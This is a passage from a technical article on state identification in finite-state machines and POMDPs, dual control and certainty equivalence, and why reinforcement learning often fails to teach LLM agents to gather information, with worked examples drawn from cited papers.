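Turning and then pulling is a homing sequence, because afterwards the machine is in e if the display shows 1 and in d if it shows 0. But it doesn't reveal whether the drawer was unlocked at the start, because turning the key first sends both a and c to c, and no later action can show which of the two the machine started in. To find that out, an agent has to pull first.

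Sometimes every possible first action destroys a difference. Mařík (2023), in *FSM Sequences*, gives a machine of this kind with four states and two inputs:

| State | Input u | Input v |
|---|---|---|
| P | Output 0, go to R | Output 0, go to S |
| Q | Output 0, go to R | Output 0, go to R |
| R | Output 1, go to Q | Output 0, go to S |
| S | Output 1, go to P | Output 0, go to Q |

No two of these states are equivalent. For example, the sequence v, v, u produces 0, 0, 0 from P and 0, 0, 1 from Q. But there is no distinguishing sequence for the whole machine. An experimenter who begins with u can never tell P from Q, because both produce 0 and go to R. Beginning with v makes P and R indistinguishable in the same way.

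With two copies of the machine in the same unknown state, the experimenter could identify the starting state by applying u to one copy and starting the other with v. With only one copy, the experimenter can still find the present state by applying u twice. If the outputs are 0 then 1, the machine is now in Q, and if they are 1 then 0, it is in R. In the latter case, the second u gives no further information about the starting state, but it sends both remaining candidates to R, so the experimenter knows the present state.

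The sequence u, v, u, u leaves this machine in R whatever state it started in, so an experimenter could use it without reading any output. Computer scientists call this a synchronizing sequence, and it works like the reset button mentioned earlier. The drawer has no such sequence, because it can't leave the jammed state or the open state once it is there.

Every machine without equivalent states has a homing sequence. To see why, suppose the experimenter picks two states that the machine might now be in and applies a sequence that separates them. The outputs rule out at least one candidate. The experimenter needs at most n − 1 such sequences, each at most n − 1 inputs long, so (n − 1)² inputs are always enough.

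### The difficulty of finding an experiment

An experimenter can fix the whole sequence of inputs in advance or choose each input after seeing the last output. The adaptive approach can succeed where no fixed sequence does, and it is also much easier to plan. *Testing finite-state machines* (Lee and Yannakakis, 1994) proved that deciding whether a fixed sequence can tell all of a machine's states apart is PSPACE-complete. This means the problem has no known efficient solution, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. For some machines that have such a sequence, the length of the shortest one is exponential in the number of states.

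Lee and Yannakakis found an algorithm that decides in polynomial time whether a suitable adaptive experiment exists. If one does, it can also be constructed efficiently, and the number of inputs it needs grows no faster than the square of the number of states. An adaptive experiment only has to keep apart the states that fit the outputs so far, whereas a fixed sequence has to work for every possible run of outputs.

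These results depend on the machine being deterministic and accepting every input in every state. In *Synchronizing and Homing Experiments for Input/output Automata*, Kushik, Yevtushenko and colleagues (2017) note that homing and synchronizing sequences can become exponentially long when chance affects the next state and some inputs are unavailable in some states. Yenigun, Yevtushenko and Kushik (2018) report that choosing inputs adaptively makes planning easier in some of these cases. An action limit that applies only in certain situations also makes some inputs unavailable in some states, so the agent may find it harder to work out a separating experiment even if one still exists.

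### Predictions in place of hidden states

With noise, a single run rarely settles which state the environment was in, and one has to compare probabilities instead of outputs. Predictive state representations, or PSRs, which Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh introduced in 2001, are built from such probabilities. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "turn the key, see 0, pull the handle, see 1". Its prediction is the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions:

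p(test | history) = Pr(o₁, …, oₖ | history, a₁, …, aₖ)

A PSR describes the agent's situation by a list of such predictions, without mentioning hidden states. For a POMDP with n states, at most n well-chosen tests are enough, because the prediction for any other test is a weighted sum of the predictions for those tests.

In the tiger problem, one test is enough once the agent also uses the fact that probabilities add up to 1. If b is the belief that the tiger is on the left, the prediction for "listen, hear left" is

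0.85b + 0.15(1 − b) = 0.15 + 0.7b

The prediction is 0.5 at b = 0.5 and 0.745 after one sound from the left. The prediction and the belief each determine the other.

Two states are equivalent relative to a set of permitted actions if every test made from those actions has the same probability from both. Removing an action removes every test that contains it. Without listening, the only tests left in the tiger problem involve opening doors, and their probabilities don't depend on where the tiger is now.

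In the drawer example, the test "turn, see 0, pull, see 1" has probability 1 from state a and 0 from state b. Banning either x or y removes this test. Two actions together can therefore provide more information than the sum of what each provides alone, because some tests contain both.

Noise can also preserve a difference that a reliable action would erase. If the key turns only 90% of the time, turning it and pulling once opens the drawer with probability 0.9 from a and 1 from c, so the outcome still depends on the starting state. A single attempt gives little evidence about whether the drawer started in a or c. The next section covers how fast such evidence builds up.

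### When the agent must learn the machine

Moore's experimenter has a full description of the machine and can take as many steps as the experiment needs. Without the description, the problem is impossible to solve unless one makes other assumptions. Lee and Yannakakis point out that for any finite test, one can construct a different machine that produces the same outputs. The two machines may differ only in a part that the test never reaches.

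They consider a tester who has the design of a machine and wants to check that a sealed device matches it. Researchers usually assume that the device doesn't change during the test and has no more states than the design. They also assume that in the design, one can get from any state to any other. If there is a reset that always works, the tester can then be certain after a number of inputs proportional to

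p · n³

where p is the number of different inputs and n the number of states. For some machines, no shorter test will do. Ten times as many states can therefore mean a test a thousand times as long, even though the tester knows what to look for.

An explorer without a planned sequence of actions can need far more of them. Suppose a keypad with two buttons opens a door after the right sequence of 20 presses and goes back to the start after any wrong one. Someone who knows the code can tell this keypad from a dummy in 20 presses, while someone who presses at random needs 2²¹ − 2 presses on average, or about 2.1 million, to open the door. Both people are permitted the same actions and could in principle learn the same facts from them.

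Trying the wrong key also jams the drawer's lock, so the agent can't start again. An agent that already knows how the drawer works can plan for this, but one that has to learn how it works needs many drawers or someone to repair the lock.

### Learning when different states give the same readings

*Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (Shaw, Manderson and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that knows which actions and observations are possible, but not how many hidden states there are or how they behave. Earlier methods of this type could recover a complete POMDP only if each action alone gave every state a different distribution of observations. The new method combines evidence from several actions. For example, if looking left singles out state A and looking right singles out state B, the two together separate A, B and a third state C.

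The method relies on what mathematicians call full-rank actions. When an agent takes such an action, different beliefs beforehand always lead to different predicted beliefs afterwards, so a calculation can undo the action's effect. Listening in the tiger problem qualifies, but opening a door does not, because it restarts the game. Shaw and colleagues note that many robot actions qualify because they sometimes fail and leave the state as it was. The learning works as follows:

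1. The agent acts at random for a long time and records its actions and observations.
2. A program estimates how likely each short history is to occur and be followed by each test. It arranges these figures in a Hankel matrix, with a row for each history and a column for each test.
3. The program counts how many rows are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Under the method's assumptions, this is the number of hidden states. Factoring the matrix then gives a PSR.
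4. For each full-rank action, the program undoes the change of state, which leaves the probability of each observation in each state. It then separates any two states whose probabilities differ for at least one of these actions.

States that give the same readings under all the full-rank actions stay in one group. The learner can work out the probability that the environment is in one of the group's states, but not the probability of each state. States like a and b in the drawer, which differ only in what later actions reveal, would be in the same group.

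In simulations of the tiger problem and two other small tasks, the estimates approached the true values as the data grew. A planner earned about as much reward with the learned model as with the true one. It also did about as well with a PSR, which predicts observations and rewards without identifying hidden states.

The explicit states were useful when Shaw and colleagues changed the goal after learning. The new goal was to keep the agent in the middle of a hallway, where the readings were ambiguous. When they rewarded the readings typical of the middle, the planner made unnecessary resets, because the expected mix of readings was the same whether the agent was certainly in the middle or equally likely to be at any position. Rewarding the middle state itself solved the problem, but only once the learner had enough data to estimate how actions moved the agent.

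They also prove that more data cannot split some groups. Their example has three states and three actions. "Sense" returns 1 in state 1 and 0 in the others, and does not change the state. "Reset" returns the same readings but then moves to state 1. "Float" always returns 0 and moves at random, with different probabilities in two versions of the machine. The table gives these probabilities to three decimal places, with the states numbered to make the two versions easy to compare.

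| Float from | First machine: chance of moving to 1, 2, 3 | Second machine: chance of moving to 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.400, 0.500, 0.100 | 0.400, 0.526, 0.074 |
| State 2 | 0.500, 0.100, 0.400 | 0.475, 0.126, 0.399 |
| State 3 | 0.000, 0.500, 0.500 | 0.000, 0.526, 0.474 |

Suppose an agent resets, floats, senses 0, floats again and senses once more. In the first machine, the reading of 0 means the machine was in state 2 with probability 0.833, so the chance of now reading 1 is 0.833 × 0.5, or about 0.417. In the second machine, that probability is 0.877, so the chance of reading 1 is 0.877 × 0.475, which is also about 0.417. The two machines' predictions also match for every other sequence of actions.

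States 2 and 3 are not equivalent in Moore's sense, since the next sense after floating from state 2 often reads 1, and after floating from state 3 it never does. An agent that has the description of either machine can use this to update its belief about which state it is in. But an agent that has to learn the machine can never be sure that it is in state 2, so it can't measure what happens from there. It can't tell which description is right, even with unlimited data.

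This is harmless if the reward depends only on the readings, because the same policy is then best in both machines. It matters if a designer wants to reward or forbid being in state 2, since the two descriptions differ in how often the agent is there. A further action that gave different readings in states 2 and 3 could distinguish the two descriptions, but if a designer removed that action, they would be indistinguishable again.

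## When estimation and control can be designed separately

An agent that can't see the state exactly has to estimate it and then decide what to do. Engineers would like to design these two parts separately, building the estimator without considering the goal and the controller as if the state were visible. When the dynamics are linear, the noise is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic (an LQG problem), the two parts together do as well as any design could. Control theory usually minimizes a cost, whereas reinforcement learning maximizes a reward.

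### Linear systems with constant noise

Suppose an agent has to keep a trolley near the middle of a track. At each step it pushes the trolley by an amount u, and a sensor then reads the new position:

x′ = x + u + v

y = x′ + w

Here v is a random disturbance with variance 1, and w is a sensor error with variance R. The agent incurs a cost of x² + u² at each step. Both v and w follow a normal distribution, so the agent's belief about the position is also normal, with a mean m and a variance P. The standard estimator for such systems, the Kalman filter, updates both. The variance follows the rule

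P′ = (P + 1) · R / (P + 1 + R)

The push u does not appear in this rule because the agent knows how hard it pushed. It shifts its estimate by the same u that moves the trolley, so the gap between the two stays the same. If R = 1, P settles at about 0.618 however hard the agent pushes.

The controller can ignore P because the cost is quadratic. After a push of u, the expected squared position is

(m + u)² + P + 1

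Uncertainty adds P to the cost whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect which push is best. Over a long run, the best push is −0.618m for any sensor.

| Variance of the sensor error | Variance of the belief | Best push | Average cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.618m | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0.618 | −0.618m | 2.24 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.618m | 2.62 |

Derpich and Yüksel (2022) explain in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* that the optimal controller multiplies the estimate by the same number it would apply to the true state if that state were visible, a property called certainty equivalence. Under the broader separation principle, the best action depends on past observations only through the estimate, but the rule for choosing it may differ from the one for a visible state. They add that the result still holds when the noise in a linear system is not Gaussian, although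 the best estimate is then no longer a linear function of the observations.

A cap on the size of the push would leave P at 0.618, so it wouldn't affect how accurately the agent can know the trolley's position. But the cap would change the best control rule, because an agent that can't make a large correction later may have to push earlier. A noisier sensor would raise the cost without changing the rule.

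Only the controller's design depends on the cost being quadratic. If the track ended in a drop, the less sure the agent was of its position, the further it should stay from the edge, so the controller would need P as well as m. Engineers could still design the estimator separately, because no push would change P.

### Feldbaum's dual control

Around 1960 the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum studied problems in which actions change the estimation error. He pointed out that a controller must then both steer the system and probe it, disturbing it to learn how it responds. He called this dual control.

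Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, give an example with only two decisions. The agent sees the state x exactly but doesn't know the gain b, which determines how strongly its input affects the state:

x′ = 0.7x + bu + 3.5 + v

The disturbance v has variance 0.2, and the agent's belief about b has variance 0.5. The state starts at 0, and the constant 3.5 pushes it upwards at each step. The cost is half of x₁² + x₂² + 0.2(u₀² + u₁²), so it is low when the state stays near 0 and the inputs are small. Bar-Shalom and Tse estimated the average cost of each first input from 10,000 simulated runs. The two settings in the table differ only in the agent's initial estimate of b.

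| | Initial estimate of b is −0.5 | Initial estimate of b is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First input under certainty equivalence | 5.30 | 0 |
| Average cost | 17.18 | 24.10 |
| Best first input | 2.46 | 1.67 |
| Average cost | 12.50 | 17.60 |

When the estimate is −0.5, certainty equivalence gives an input that is too large. The input u multiplies any error in the estimate of b, so a large input makes the next state unpredictable. Bar-Shalom and Tse call the resulting preference for smaller inputs "caution".

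When the estimate of b is 0, a certainty-equivalent agent assumes that inputs have no effect, so it applies none. It then learns nothing about b and has no reason to act at the second step either. The best first input, 1.67, raises the expected cost of the first step by about 0.98 but reduces the variance of b from 0.5 to about 0.06. The agent can then choose a useful second input, which lowers the expected cost by about 7.5. The sign of the first input makes no difference, because b is equally likely to be positive or negative.

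Three of the four other approximate methods that Bar-Shalom and Tse tested also began with an input of 0 in this setting. Their own method, which estimates how much future observations will reduce the cost, chose 2.40 and had an average cost of 18.70. But it did worse than some simpler methods in other settings. In five of the seven settings, the best first input was smaller than the certainty-equivalent one, so an agent that always probed with larger inputs when uncertain would often do worse.

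### The condition for no dual effect

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974), in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, looked for the exact boundary between problems with and without a role for probing. Their definition starts from the estimation error, the difference between the true state and its expected value given everything the agent has observed and done:

eₖ = xₖ − E[xₖ | y₁, …, yₖ, u₁, …, uₖ₋₁]

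Control has no dual effect of second order if the variance of this error, given the same information, does not depend on past inputs. For a state with several components, the condition applies to the whole covariance matrix. Similar conditions exist for higher moments, such as skewness, but the second-order condition matters most when the cost is quadratic.

Their theorem covers systems with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, but the sensor can be non-linear. For these systems, certainty equivalence is optimal for every choice of the cost's weights if and only if control has no dual effect of second order. The "if" part follows the trolley argument. If inputs can't change the error variance, uncertainty adds the same amount to the cost of every plan, so the agent can ignore it when comparing them.

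Derpich and Yüksel found a mistake in the proof of the "only if" part, and a counterexample to the claim itself. In a simple version, a position starts with mean 0 and variance 1, and then changes by

x₂ = x₁ + u₁ + v₁

where v₁ also has variance 1. The sensor returns nothing useful at the first step. At the second, it reports only whether the position is positive or negative.

Before this report, x₂ has mean u₁ and variance 2. If u₁ = 0, both answers are equally likely, and the report reduces the variance to 0.73. If u₁ = 2, the answer is "positive" 92% of the time and usually reveals little, so the variance falls only to 1.41 on average. The input therefore has a dual effect. But certainty equivalence also gives an input of 0, because the estimate of x₁ is 0. The same input is best for control and for learning, so certainty equivalence is optimal despite the dual effect.

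The original proof relied on the fact that the certainty-equivalent input usually changes with the designer's penalty on inputs. The input that gives the most accurate estimate doesn't depend on that penalty, so the two seemed unable to coincide at every penalty. But when the estimate is 0, the certainty-equivalent input is 0 at any penalty.

This coincidence depends on the initial estimate. If it were 1, a certainty-equivalent controller would push the position towards 0 but stop short, because the objective penalizes pushing. A slightly harder push would make the sign more informative, so certainty equivalence would no longer be optimal. The counterexample disproves the general claim, but it isn't evidence that one can usually ignore a dual effect.

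Derpich and Yüksel's replacement condition is more useful in practice. The 1974 definition requires the error to be the same for every sequence of inputs, including ones that no sensible controller would use. Their condition requires this only across a set of policies that includes an optimal policy and the certainty-equivalent one. They prove that this is enough for certainty equivalence to be optimal.

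One of their examples has a sensor that is perfect while the position stays within M of the centre and noisy beyond that. The starting position is at most A from the centre, and each disturbance is at most B. If the best controller for a visible state multiplies the position by ρ at each step, where ρ is between −1 and 1, the position never goes beyond

M = A + B / (1 − |ρ|)

With A = B = 1 and ρ = 0.5, M is 3. A large enough input could still push the position past M and make the sensor noisy, so the 1974 condition fails. The new condition holds because the controller never needs such an input. If a designer banned every policy that could take the position past M, the 1974 condition would hold too, without worsening performance.

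### Unknown gains and capped inputs

Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, use a model with almost nothing in it except a dual effect:

y = θu + e

Here θ is an unknown constant, u is the input the agent chooses, and e is noise with variance 1. The agent could be testing how strongly a motor responds to a voltage. If its belief about θ has variance P, the variance after one observation is

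P′ = P / (1 + Pu²)

The rule is simpler in terms of precision, which is 1 divided by the variance:

1/P′ = 1/P + u²

Each step therefore adds u² to the precision. An input of 0 adds nothing, because the agent then observes only noise. Starting from P = 1, one step at u = 1 doubles the precision and halves the variance. If a designer caps inputs at 0.1, each step adds at most 0.01, so the same halving takes at least 100 steps.

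| Cap on each input | Steps needed to halve the variance | Lowest variance after 10 steps | Lowest variance after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.999 | 0.91 |

A cap on the size of actions is thus a cap on the rate of learning. It doesn't limit the total, because an agent with enough time can still learn θ as accurately as it likes. If the designer also limits the agent to T steps with inputs no larger than c, the variance can't fall below

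P₀ / (1 + P₀ · T · c²)

where P₀ is the initial variance. A budget for the sum of the squared inputs would also bound the total, however the agent divided it between steps.

The cap may also increase the agent's total input. One input of 1 provides as much information about θ as 100 inputs of 0.1, but the small inputs add up to 10. If wear on a machine is proportional to the total input, learning θ with the small inputs causes ten times as much wear. If wear is proportional to the sum of the squared inputs, both plans cause the same amount.

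These figures assume that θ stays constant. If θ instead drifts, adding 0.01 to the variance at each step, inputs capped at 1 can still reduce the variance to about 0.095 after an observation. With inputs capped at 0.1, each observation removes only about as much uncertainty as the drift adds, so the variance stays close to 1 however many observations the agent makes. A cap on input size can therefore limit what an agent knows, even with unlimited time, if the hidden state changes fast enough.

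### When better estimates have no later value

Inputs in this model always affect the estimation error, so the 1974 condition does not hold. Wang and colleagues ask when certainty equivalence is still the best choice at a single step.

In one of their cases, the ideal input is θ itself and the cost is (u − θ)². The expected cost of one step is

(u − m)² + P

so an agent with only one step left should choose u = m. With two steps left, it also has to consider the cost of the last one, which will equal the variance that remains. The total is

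(u − m)² + P + P / (1 + Pu²)

If m = 1 and P = 1, the best first input is about 1.20. The agent chooses an input slightly above its estimate because it learns more about θ from a larger input.

The difference can be much greater when the estimate is 0. If m = 0 and P = 4, a certainty-equivalent agent chooses u = 0 at both steps, learns nothing, and has an expected cost of 8. An input of 0.87 at the first step cuts the variance from 4 to 1 and the total expected cost to 5.75. Over a longer task, the certainty-equivalent agent would keep choosing 0, much as the QMDP agent in the tiger problem keeps choosing the free wait.

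But acting on the estimate can still be optimal when the agent's input affects what it will know. Suppose the agent will later incur a cost of θ², whatever it does. Before the next observation, it expects this cost to be m² + P. A larger input will leave a smaller variance, but it also lets the estimate move further from m, which raises the expected square of the new estimate by the same amount. The expected later cost is therefore the same for every input, so the agent should choose the input that is best for the current step.

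Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let J(m, P) be the expected later cost when the agent's belief has mean m and variance P, and let φ(θ) be the later cost if the agent knew θ exactly. Under some smoothness conditions, J is unaffected by the input for every belief if, and only if,

J(m, P) = E[φ(θ)]

with the average taken over the agent's belief. In other words, learning θ would not reduce the expected later cost. Any such J satisfies

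∂J/∂P = ½ · ∂²J/∂m²

which physicists know as the heat equation, with the variance in the place of time. A designer can check this equation directly, without having to calculate the expected cost for every possible input.

They also split any later cost J into E[φ(θ)] and a remainder, and show that only the remainder can give the agent a reason to probe. When J is the true cost of continuing optimally, this remainder is the value of learning θ exactly.

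The result covers one decision at a time, so it doesn't show that certainty equivalence is optimal for a whole task. Wang and colleagues allow later costs that no real control problem would produce, including some that increase as information improves. Their condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the input that is best now may happen to be best for later steps too, as with the sign sensor.

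### Sensors that work better in some places

In the trolley problem, the sensor is equally accurate everywhere, but the accuracy of many real sensors varies. For example, a radio signal is harder to measure when its source is farther away, and a camera is of little use in the dark. In *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, Corva (2026) changes only this feature of an otherwise linear system and finds that the change is enough to create a dual effect.

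In Corva's smallest example, the agent is at position 0 on average, with variance 1. It moves by u, and a disturbance adds 1 to the variance, so its predicted position has mean u and variance 2. The information gained from the next reading, in nats, is

½ ln((2 + R) / R)

If R is always 1, the agent gains 0.55 nats wherever it goes. Now suppose the variance of the sensor error grows with distance from the centre, so that

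R(x) = 1 + x²

| Move | Variance of the sensor error | Information gain | Variance of the belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 0 | 1 | 0.55 nats | 0.67 |
| Move to 2 | 5 | 0.17 nats | 1.43 |

Now staying at 0 provides about three times as much information as moving to 2. The information term in expected free energy is the same for every plan when the noise is constant, so it can't affect the agent's choice. When the noise depends on position, the term favours places where the sensor works well.

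The exact numbers depend on an approximation in which Corva's agent calculates the sensor noise as if it were certain to be at its predicted position. If it instead averages the noise over its possible positions, the variance is 3 for staying and 7 for moving, and the gains fall to 0.26 and 0.13 nats. Staying is still better, but only by a factor of two. Corva proves the general result for agents that use approximations of this kind and leaves open whether it holds for exact Bayesian beliefs, which are not normal distributions when the noise depends on the state.

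Corva also shows that an agent's actions can change what it learns without changing how much it learns. Suppose the hidden state has two components, each with variance 1, and the agent can move to either of two places. The sensor errors for the first and second components have variances 1 and 2 in one place, and 2 and 1 in the other. The agent gains 0.55 nats of information in total in either place, but the variance falls to 0.50 for the component with the better sensor and 0.67 for the other. A designer who wanted to keep one component private could not tell the two places apart by monitoring only total information gain.

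A sensor that reports only a few fixed categories has a similar effect, even if it makes no errors. In an example from *Separated design of encoder and controller for networked linear quadratic optimal control* (Rabi, Ramesh and Johansson, 2014), a controller learns only whether a position is below −1.6, between −1.6 and 1.6, or above 1.6. The position starts at 2, and each step adds a disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.7. The penalty depends far more on the final position than on the intermediate position or the inputs.

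A certainty-equivalent controller aims for an intermediate position of about 0.67, where the sensor has a 91% chance of reporting the middle category. If the controller aims for 1.6 instead, the middle and upper categories are equally likely, and it gets a better estimate before its last input. On Rabi and colleagues' figures, aiming for 1.6 lowers the expected cost from about 0.85 to 0.73, even though it moves the position less far towards 0.

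They prove that certainty equivalence is optimal again if engineers can design both the controller and the encoder, the program that assigns positions to categories. The best encoder accounts for the controller's inputs. If an input shifts the expected position by 1, the encoder can shift its thresholds by 1 too, so the input doesn't affect how informative the categories are. This may not work if the designer restricts the controller or the encoder, for example by allowing only inputs between −1 and 1 or thresholds within a fixed range. A limit on actions alone, or on observations alone, can therefore make it necessary to design estimation and control together.

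Engineers can sometimes restore the separation. Ramesh, Sandberg and colleagues study sensors that send a reading only when the state meets some criterion (*On the Dual Effect in State-Based Scheduling of Networked Control Systems*). The controller's past inputs affect the state, so they also affect when readings arrive. Removing the effect of past inputs from the criterion makes certainty equivalence optimal for the controller, but the resulting schedule is not the best one.

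### A test for a given system

To find out whether estimation and control are separable in a particular system, a designer can check whether any permitted action changes how precisely later observations determine the hidden state. An action can do this even if the sensor noise stays the same. In the model y = θu + e, for example, the noise level is constant, but a larger input u makes the observation y depend more on θ.

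The designer can answer the question in three steps:

1. List the hidden facts that matter, including unknown constants such as the gain of a motor.
2. Choose two permitted sequences of actions of the same length, and calculate or simulate the variance of the agent's error after each.
3. Compare the variances for each hidden fact separately, and repeat with other sequences.

Comparing sequences of actions is important because an action may reveal nothing itself but make a later one informative, as turning the key did in the drawer example. In a linear system with known constants and fixed noise, the equations cover every sequence, so they show whether a dual effect exists. In most other systems, simulation can prove that a dual effect exists but can't rule one out, because the designer may not have tried the right sequence.

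The designer should also check whether actions add uncertainty. Suppose the trolley's wheels slip, so that a push of u moves it by u on average but with an extra variance of 0.1u². The variance before each reading is now P + 1 + 0.1u², so hard pushes leave the agent less certain. The trolley problem then has a dual effect even though its sensor hasn't changed.

If no permitted action changes the error, engineers can build the estimator separately, and limiting the agent's actions will not change how accurately it can know the hidden state. This condition holds for the warning light on the faulty machine as long as every permitted action keeps the light in the agent's view. It does not hold in RockSample, because walking towards a rock makes the next reading more reliable.

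A system that fails the test may still have a certainty-equivalent optimal policy, for any of the reasons identified by Derpich and Yüksel or by Wang and colleagues. That is enough for an engineer who only wants good performance, but not for a designer who wants to limit what the agent can find out. The informative actions are still available, and an agent that has a different goal or makes mistakes might take them. The relevant condition for this designer is Bar-Shalom and Tse's stricter one, applied to every sequence of actions the agent is permitted to take.

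## How agents learn to gather information, and why training often fails to teach it

A planner that has a model of a POMDP can calculate what an observation is worth before making it. Most trained agents have no such model. They attempt a task many times, and a training algorithm makes the actions from the better attempts more likely. Often the only reward comes at the end, so the agent gets no direct signal about whether a particular question or observation was useful.

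### Learning to look from the final reward

Suppose a prize worth 1 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. The agent can open a door at once, or first give up 0.1 to look through a window that shows where the prize is. If it opens the correct door 90% of the time after looking, it earns 0.8 on average when it looks and 0.5 when it doesn't.

Policy-gradient methods, which developers often use to train language models, turn this difference into a habit. After each batch of attempts, they change the weights of the agent's neural network in the direction

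Σₜ Aₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

Here π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability the policy gave action aₜ after history hₜ, and the gradient ∇ points towards weights that make that action more likely. The advantage Aₜ measures how much better the attempt turned out than expected. Looking has a positive advantage on average, so the agent looks more often, even though the reward has no term for looking. Gökbakan and colleagues' four-legged robot learned to aim its camera from a reward of this kind.

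The signal is noisy because an agent can look and still fail, or guess and succeed. In the door example, it takes about 15 attempts with looking and 15 without before the expected difference of 0.3 is twice its standard error. If, after looking, the agent opened the door it saw only 65% of the time, the difference would shrink to 0.05, and it would take about 760 of each.

The agent also has to remember at the door what it saw through the window, but it doesn't need an explicit belief. Chattopadhayay and Halder point out that the belief is a function of the history, so a policy that receives the whole history can in principle do anything a policy based on the belief can. A recurrent network compresses the history into a list of numbers that it updates at each step, and a language model rereads a transcript of it. Training favours whatever memory leads to better choices later, whether or not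 it resembles a probability distribution.

A transcript may be a poor substitute in practice. In the tiger problem, the order of the sounds makes no difference to an optimal agent, but a language model receives a different text for each order and may choose differently. A long transcript may also exceed the context window, and the program running the agent then has to cut or summarize it.

### The circular difficulty

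The look was valuable because the agent usually acted on it. At the start of training, an agent may neither look much nor make good use of what it sees. Let p be the probability that it looks, and q the probability that it then opens the door it saw. Its expected return is

J = 0.5 + p · (q − 0.6)

Raising p therefore changes the return at a rate of q − 0.6, and raising q changes it at a rate of p.

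| Agent | Gain from looking more often | Gain from using the view better |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely looks, then picks at random (p = 0.05, q = 0.5) | −0.1 | 0.05 |
| Rarely looks, but uses the view (p = 0.05, q = 0.9) | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Often looks, then picks at random (p = 0.9, q = 0.5) | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Often looks and uses the view (p = 0.9, q = 0.9) | 0.3 | 0.9 |

For the agent in the first row, looking lowers the expected reward by 0.1, so training discourages it. But the agent can learn to use the view only when it looks, which it rarely does. With a standard policy-gradient rule, it needs about ten times as many updates to raise q from 0.5 to 0.6 as an agent that looks half the time. If training averaged over endless attempts, the agent would eventually learn to use the view, because p would never reach exactly zero. With a limited number of attempts, it may stop looking before it learns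 this.

Researchers had already described this problem in meta-reinforcement learning, where an agent explores an unfamiliar environment and then has to solve a task there. Evan Liu and three colleagues, who introduced the DREAM method in 2021, called it a chicken-and-egg problem because an agent needs to be able to use what it finds in order to learn to explore, but it can't learn to use that information until exploration provides it. They trained the two abilities separately. The task-solving part received an identifier for each training environment, from which it learned which facts mattered, and the exploring part earned reward for recovering those facts. In the door example, this would mean telling the agent where the prize is until it reliably opens the right door, and only then training it to look.

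### Information self-locking

*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in language models that have to ask questions. The paper divides an agent's behaviour into action selection, which determines what evidence the agent receives, and belief tracking, which determines how the agent interprets it. In information self-locking, both stay weak because each depends on the other.

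Zou and colleagues first measured the two abilities in two tasks. In the preference task, a simulated user gives different, hidden weights to several attributes of a product. The agent picks two items and some of their attributes, and the user says which item is better on those attributes. A comparison counts as informative if each item is better on at least one of the chosen attributes, since otherwise the answer is obvious in advance. They measured belief tracking by how much closer the agent's estimate moved to the user's true preferences.

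The medical task, MediQ, gives the agent a short case description and a multiple-choice question. Before answering, the agent can question a patient played by another language model. Action selection is measured by the number of new clinical facts that each question to the patient brings out. Belief tracking is measured by the change in the agent's confidence in the correct answer relative to the strongest alternative.

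During training, the agents earned more reward but did not ask more informative questions, and sometimes asked worse ones. Their belief tracking improved only a little. To find out why, Zou and colleagues kept the same sequence of questions but replaced the agents' belief updates with fixed rules or a stronger model's updates. Agents that asked better questions then earned clearly more reward. With the agents' own updates, the link between good questions and reward was weak, so training only weakly favoured good questions.

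They then replaced every patient answer with the word "Unknown" and measured how much worse the agent did.

| | Real answers | Every answer "Unknown" | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.25 | 30.50 | 10.75 |
| After training | 61.00 | 55.50 | 5.50 |

Training made the agent rely less on the answers to its questions. It raised the score with real answers by 19.75 points and the score without them by 25, so the improvement did not depend on getting more information from the patient. The agent also stuck to its first judgement more often, and a measure of how consistent its beliefs were rose from 78.7 to 92.8.

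Stubbornness is one possible explanation. Another is that the agent has learned to read the case description better, so it has less to gain from questioning the patient and, if its first judgement is right more often, less reason to change it. That would still be a problem for a developer who wants an agent that asks good questions, because the agent would not have learned to ask them and the final score would not show this.

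### How the trap works

Zou and colleagues also prove a theorem about how fast an agent can get out. They define the informativeness of action selection, I, as the expected rise in the probability of the true state if exact Bayesian updating replaced the agent's own. They define belief-tracking ability, C, as the expected sum of the rises in the probability the agent assigns to the true state. Falls don't count, so if that probability goes from 0.3 to 0.6, back to 0.3 and up to 0.6 again, the rises total 0.6, although the net gain is only 0.3.

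When both I and C are small, one update with step size η can raise them by no more than about

rise in I ≤ η · α · C

rise in C ≤ η · (β_I · I + β_C · C)

where α, β_I and β_C are positive constants that depend on the task. In words, an agent that can't use evidence gets almost no signal to seek it, and an agent that neither seeks nor uses evidence gets almost no signal to use it better. The door example behaves in much the same way, except that the charge for looking can make the first signal negative.

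The theorem sets a minimum delay but does not show that the agent stays stuck permanently. Both limits grow in proportion to the current abilities, so they allow exponential growth from a low base. If the three constants were 1 and the step size 0.01, two equally weak abilities would need roughly 150 updates to become ten times as strong, even at the fastest rate the limits allow. The proof also assumes much of its conclusion, namely that the agent's belief-tracking ability limits how much it benefits from its observations. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem that real training behaves like this.

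Sampling more attempts doesn't necessarily help. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models, compares several attempts at the same task and favours those that beat the group's average. If an agent looks in 5% of its attempts, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no attempt that looks, so the algorithm can't compare looking with not looking. Zou and colleagues report that self-locking can arise with GRPO and a related method, as well as with PPO, which they used for most of their experiments.

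### Giving credit to useful questions

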